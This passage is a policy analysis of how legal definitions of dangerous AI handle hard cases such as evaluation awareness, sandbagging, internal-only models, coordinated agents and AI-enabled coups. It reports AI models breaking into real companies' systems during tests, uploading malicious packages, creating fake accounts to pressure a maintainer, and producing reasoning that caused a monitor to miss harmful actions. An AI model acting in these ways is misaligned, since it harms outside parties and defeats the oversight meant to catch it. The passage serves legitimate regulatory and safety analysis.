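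A threshold for company spending would still cover Anthropic. OpenAI's Charter definition would cover a model only if it outperformed people at most paid work. The British threat test, in Section 3 of ControlAI's draft, has no compute threshold either, but nobody knows whether today's leading models could get around the police well enough to damage national security.

### A model that recognizes tests

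AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) presents results from the institute's pre-release tests of recent models. In 96% of cases in one test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). In the full paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than they expected.

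The 96% figure doesn't show that the model behaved differently because of its suspicion. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses a more direct measure. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity and had another model judge the results. In 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, the judge found that awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. But cheema points out that Anthropic discloses almost nothing about how the model's behavior changed, or by how much.

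An ability-based definition may miss a model that shows less ability than it has, which researchers call sandbagging. According to *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), the law firm CMS's summary of an earlier AISI report, models could sometimes sandbag when told to, but there was no evidence yet that they did so spontaneously. The AISI report predates the models of 2026.

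Sandbagging would make a test underestimate a model's ability. Suppose a law covers any model that completes at least half of a set of dangerous tasks. A model that could complete 70% of them, but deliberately failed four in ten of those, would score 42% and fall outside the law. A low score could therefore mean that the model lacks the ability or that it didn't use it, though a high score is still good evidence of ability as long as the model hasn't memorized the answers.

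Section 3 has the same weakness, because regulators would need tests to apply it. ControlAI's draft allows inspectors to keep a test secret from a model's developer, but the model may still recognize that it is being tested. Compute and spending thresholds avoid this problem because those figures come from a company's records.

### A model used only inside its company

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported for Axios that Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and have struggled to make them safe enough to release. Axios spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. People at both companies are discussing whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some insiders want to stop training new ones.

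An internal model may have access to the company's code, its computing clusters and the training of its successor. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rates catastrophic harm from outside use as unlikely compared with harm from the company's own internal use. That comparison covers misalignment that Anthropic already knows about or that appears only in particular contexts. The danger can also begin during testing. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during safety tests.

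Whether a law covers an internal model depends on when its duties begin.

| Text | Training | Internal use | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | The developer must join the testing program | The duty continues, but nothing forbids internal use | Illegal unless the developer has joined |
| EU AI Act | The developer must notify the Commission once it meets or expects to meet the threshold | Mostly outside the Act | Full duties apply |
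| California's SB 53 | The law covers a developer that has started a large enough run | Large developers must assess catastrophic risks | Developers must publish information about the model |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | An emergency order can stop it | An emergency order can stop it | An emergency order can stop it |
| ControlAI's draft | Developing superintelligence is a crime | Operating it is a crime | Deploying it is a crime |

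In the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, a developer "deploys" a model by giving someone access to it "outside the custody of the developer". A company can make a lot of money from a model without giving anyone outside access. Mills describes how an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem that had been open for more than 150 years. Anyone can read such a proof without access to the model. A company could likewise sell drug designs or software produced by an internal model without deploying the model under the bill.

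The EU AI Act's preamble excludes a model that a company uses only for internal processes, if those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A company that used a secret model to write training data for its public one might not qualify for this exclusion, since the secret model would arguably be essential to the product. SB 53 requires large developers to send summaries of their internal risk assessments to the state, normally every three months, but only for models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

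Thresholds for compute and company spending work well for models that a company keeps internal, but definitions based on paid work or revenue don't. The main weakness of rules that begin at release, such as the approval requirement in the MONITOR Act, is that they give a company a reason not to release its strongest model. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

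### Many agents that are dangerous only together

A group of AI agents can be dangerous even if each one is fairly harmless, because they can divide a job so that no single agent does anything alarming. For example, one could collect the names of a power company's employees, another could write them friendly messages and a third could sort the replies.

Running many copies of an agent can also make up for its lack of skill. Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance of getting into a protected network. A regulator who tested it 100 times would have about a 90% chance of seeing no successes. If 5,000 copies each made one independent attempt, the chance that at least one got in would be over 99%.

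Compute thresholds apply to each model separately. Training a group of 60 different models with 3×10^24 operations each takes 1.8×10^26 operations in total, but every model is below even the European threshold. A group of 5,000 copies of one model has the same training compute as a single copy.

Tests of general or dangerous abilities also usually examine one model at a time. After its own security incidents in 2026, Anthropic said it was adapting its evaluations to include settings with several agents. Legal wording can also fit groups of agents badly. For example, the U.S. Senate text of the Hawley-Blumenthal bill defines an AI system as "a particular model, program, or tool".

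ControlAI's draft defines an AI system more loosely, so a court could treat 5,000 agents under one operator as a single system. A court would find that harder if the agents belonged to hundreds of owners who had never met. Section 35 requires the government to report every year on the "aggregation or coalescence of capabilities" that could bring a dangerous skill close to a level that threatens national security, but the definition in section 3 contains nothing similar.

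Economic definitions also miss this case. The Charter uses the plural "systems", which could cover a group of agents that together outperformed people at most work, but a group can be dangerous long before it reaches that level. A spending threshold also misses such a group if each owner spends little.

### Gradual disempowerment and AI-enabled coups

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their future without any AI seizing power. Companies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI fills those roles, these institutions can neglect people and still prosper. Competition makes this worse, because a company that waits for human approval may lose business to one that doesn't. One reply is that people could use their own AI to defend their interests, but that works only if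 they notice the problem while they still have enough influence to act.

Suppose officials at a benefits office reject 20% of an AI's recommendations in its first year, 5% in its third and almost none in its sixth. They have handed over the decisions to the AI, even though it hasn't changed. Definitions based on training compute or ability miss this shift because they describe the system, not how much people rely on it.

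A prosecutor could try to apply Section 3 here because it covers systems that could "displace" the government. But ministers who choose to follow a machine's advice are still exercising their functions, and any damage to national security would be hard to identify. The threat half of the Sanders-Casar definition also fits poorly, because it requires a system that could plan and carry out humanity's disempowerment, and in this case nobody plans it.

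An economic definition comes closest to catching the risk that people lose influence over their institutions, because when AI does most of a country's paid work, those institutions have lost one of their main reasons to need people. But wages are only a rough guide to influence, since officials who handle benefits claims may keep their full salaries for approving decisions they no longer read.

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill addresses this kind of harm more directly outside its definition of superintelligence. Its testing program would study "adverse AI incidents", which include "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets". But a slow change across a whole society is hardly an "incident", and testing one model won't reveal it.

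In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe a nearly opposite danger, that a few people could use AI to take over a state. Coup leaders have always needed the cooperation of many people, including soldiers and officials, who can refuse. A leader with AI that could do their jobs would need far fewer of them. The paper's main concerns are AI workforces loyal to one leader, secret loyalties built into systems that others use, and a small group's exclusive access to the strongest models. The AI doesn't have to disobey anyone, and it is more useful to the leader the more reliably it obeys.

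Whether section 3 covers such a system depends on who leads the coup. If a general or a company executive uses the system to overcome ministers and the police, it fits the definition well. If a prime minister uses it to rule without Parliament and ignore the courts, it fits less well, because the government is giving the orders and section 3 doesn't list Parliament or the courts. The draft does bind the government, but a government planning a coup would be in charge of investigating itself, because the Home Secretary authorizes the inspections and issues the emergency orders, or chooses the public authority that does so.

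SB 53's list of dangers misses a coup of this kind almost entirely, because a person directs the system and it never evades its user's control. A compute threshold or a test of general ability would probably identify the model as powerful, but wouldn't show whose instructions it follows. A spending threshold might cover an AI company whose executives planned such a coup, but not a government that planned one.

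### A human-level system that stays under control

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system that matches an educated adult at most kinds of mental work. It accepts corrections, shuts down when the staff tell it to and refuses to help with weapons. A law meant to prevent catastrophes would be too broad if it restricted this system.

As its sponsors summarize it, the Sanders-Casar bill would ban the system, but the introduced text could ban it only through the list of precursor traits. The Charter's definition would include the system if it outperformed people at most paid work. A compute threshold might or might not cover it, depending on how efficiently the developer trained it. Under SB 53, covering the system by mistake would do little harm.

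Section 3 does best in this case, since one system with the abilities of an ordinary adult can't defeat the police. The answer is less certain if the system is copied, because a hundred thousand copies running around the clock would work as many hours a week as 420,000 people with 40-hour jobs. Together they might be able to seriously damage national security, and under section 3 it wouldn't matter that they had always obeyed.

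### Ability and disposition

The hospital's system is safe because of its disposition, meaning what it tends to do. Most legal definitions depend on ability, meaning what a system can do, so they can't distinguish a safe system from a dangerous one with equal abilities.

Alignment researchers study disposition. AISI (2026) defines alignment as whether a model "reliably acts as intended, including respecting the limits it has been given". Loss of control usually requires both ability and disposition, since a system must be able to escape or resist people and must also do so. Misuse requires only that the system be able to cause harm, because a person supplies the bad intentions.

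The Hawley-Blumenthal bill is unusual because it also defines two kinds of conduct, a "loss-of-control scenario" and "scheming behavior". Both, and attempts at either, count as adverse AI incidents. The testing program would collect data on how likely each advanced system is to cause such incidents.

A loss-of-control scenario can take any of seven forms, and nearly all of them are broad enough to cover ordinary malfunctions.

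| What the system does | An ordinary example |
|---|---|
| Acts against its instructions or programming | A calendar assistant books Tuesday instead of Wednesday |
| Departs from rules that people set | A chatbot writes 300 words despite a limit of 200 |
| Changes its rules or safety limits without permission | A coding agent turns off a warning that keeps interrupting it |
| Works outside its intended scope | A shoe store's chatbot does a customer's homework |
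| Pursues goals its designers didn't intend | A racing program drives in circles to collect points |
| Undermines oversight or shutdown | A program deletes its activity log to free up disk space |
| Behaves unpredictably in some other way that harms humanity | None |

Only the last form mentions harm. The more natural reading is that any one of the seven is enough to count as a loss-of-control scenario, although a lawyer could argue that the last form's opening word, "otherwise", implies that the first six must also be harmful to humanity. If any one is enough, testers who ran a million sessions and found 20,000 ignored instructions and five serious attempts to prevent a shutdown would record 20,005 loss-of-control scenarios.

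A definition this broad is tolerable in a research program, where officials can sort the serious cases from the trivial ones, but it would not work as a trigger for shutting down a model, because every model would meet it.

"Scheming behavior" is much narrower. It means behavior "to deceive human designers or operators", such as hiding abilities and objectives or trying to undermine oversight. A model that did badly on a test on purpose would qualify, but one that lacked the skill would not, so testers would have to work out why the model did badly.

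### The Claude incidents of 2026

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models had entered real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test, the model had to break into a machine and find a hidden piece of data. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected, and the prompts didn't specify which systems they could attack.

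Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the exercise's fictional target. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's systems, then stopped when it concluded the company was real. An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task.

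These events were serious, but they clearly fit only one of the seven forms. The models worked outside their intended scope, since nobody had meant them to attack outsiders. The shoe store's chatbot would fit this form too. The models arguably didn't act against their instructions, which were to find the data, or break any rule about targets, since Anthropic hadn't set one. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to evade oversight. The events harmed a few companies rather than humanity as a whole.

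It is harder to decide whether the models were scheming. Anthropic reports that Claude never tried to hide what it had done. But Mythos 5 kept asserting in its written reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it was not. When Anthropic later tested one of its monitoring systems on the transcript, this reasoning led the monitor to classify the activity as allowed. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, compared with about 50% when Anthropic removed the reasoning.

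Mythos 5 was also more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answer. Anthropic calls the underlying fault biased reasoning, meaning that the model interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. The bill's definition requires behavior "to deceive", and the evidence doesn't show whether the model was deceiving its operators or had reached a false belief through biased reasoning.

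In a separate incident during AISI's own tests, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. This was plainly deceptive, but it would not count as scheming under the bill because the maintainer neither designed nor operated the model.

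*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) re-created the situation in simulations. The model often attacked even in cases where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

The bill's term fits some simulated cases better. In experiments reported on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, AI agents secretly changed code and mislabeled transcripts to influence what happened later. A model that did this to its operators would clearly be scheming. But the compute threshold might have excluded some of the Claude models in the real incidents from the bill's testing program.

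### Whether ability is the safer trigger

Defenders of ability-based definitions can reply that a law shouldn't depend on a machine's intentions, because nobody can measure them reliably yet. Anthropic's changing account of the incidents supports this. In July, its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described them as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. A month later, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) named both a security failure and two alignment problems. By September, the company treated the models' behavior as misaligned and regretted relying so heavily on what Claude said it believed.

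Anthropic needed weeks to reach this view, even with the transcripts, the models and tools for examining their internal activity. A regulator with less access would have had more trouble. Anthropic also admits that its pre-release checks gave no warning of misalignment this severe, and says that building tests that reliably represent how a model will behave in use is an open research problem.

Ability also limits how much harm a bad disposition can do. A model that can't write malicious software can't upload any, even if it is disposed to. Disposition is also easier to change than ability, since someone who stole a well-behaved model could remove its restraint with a little fine-tuning and keep its skills.

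For these reasons, ability is a good basis for deciding which models need attention, but it is a poor guide to how much risk each of those models poses. When Anthropic re-created the conditions of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the later Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. If the three are equally good at hacking, a definition based on that skill puts them in the same category.

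A choice Anthropic made before releasing Mythos 5 illustrates the same problem. The company trained one version with exercises that taught the model to accept legitimate obstacles, and one without. Employees found the version without the exercises much more usable, so Anthropic released it despite its slightly worse results on alignment tests. The company now thinks leaving out the exercises was a mistake. An ability-based law would have given it no reason to prefer the safer version.

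A model that recognizes when it is being tested could hide its skills as well as its tendencies, so measuring only ability doesn't avoid the problem. A high ability score is therefore a better reason to impose duties on a model than a low score is to exempt it.

### Verdicts on the six cases

In the table, "caught" means a definition of this kind covers the system or danger, "missed" means it does not, and "unclear" means the answer depends on tests, disputed wording or who is involved. The compute column uses a threshold of 10^26 operations, and the column for named abilities assumes a list with no compute threshold. The row for the model inside its company shows whether a definition that would otherwise cover a system still does when the company keeps it in-house. For the human-level system under control, "missed" is the right result.

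| Case | Compute | General ability | Named dangerous abilities | Threat to the state | Economic impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading model under the compute threshold | Missed | Caught | Caught | Unclear | Caught by company spending, otherwise missed |
| Model that may hide its ability in tests | Caught | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Caught by company spending, otherwise unclear |
| Powerful model used only inside its company | Caught | Unclear | Caught | Caught | Caught by company spending, otherwise missed |
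| Many agents that are dangerous only together | Missed | Missed | Missed | Unclear | Missed |
| People gradually hand over decisions | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Unclear |
| Leaders use obedient AI to seize the state | Unclear | Unclear | Missed | Unclear | Unclear |
| Human-level system that stays under control | Unclear | Caught | Unclear | Missed, unless copies count together | Caught if it outperforms people at most work |
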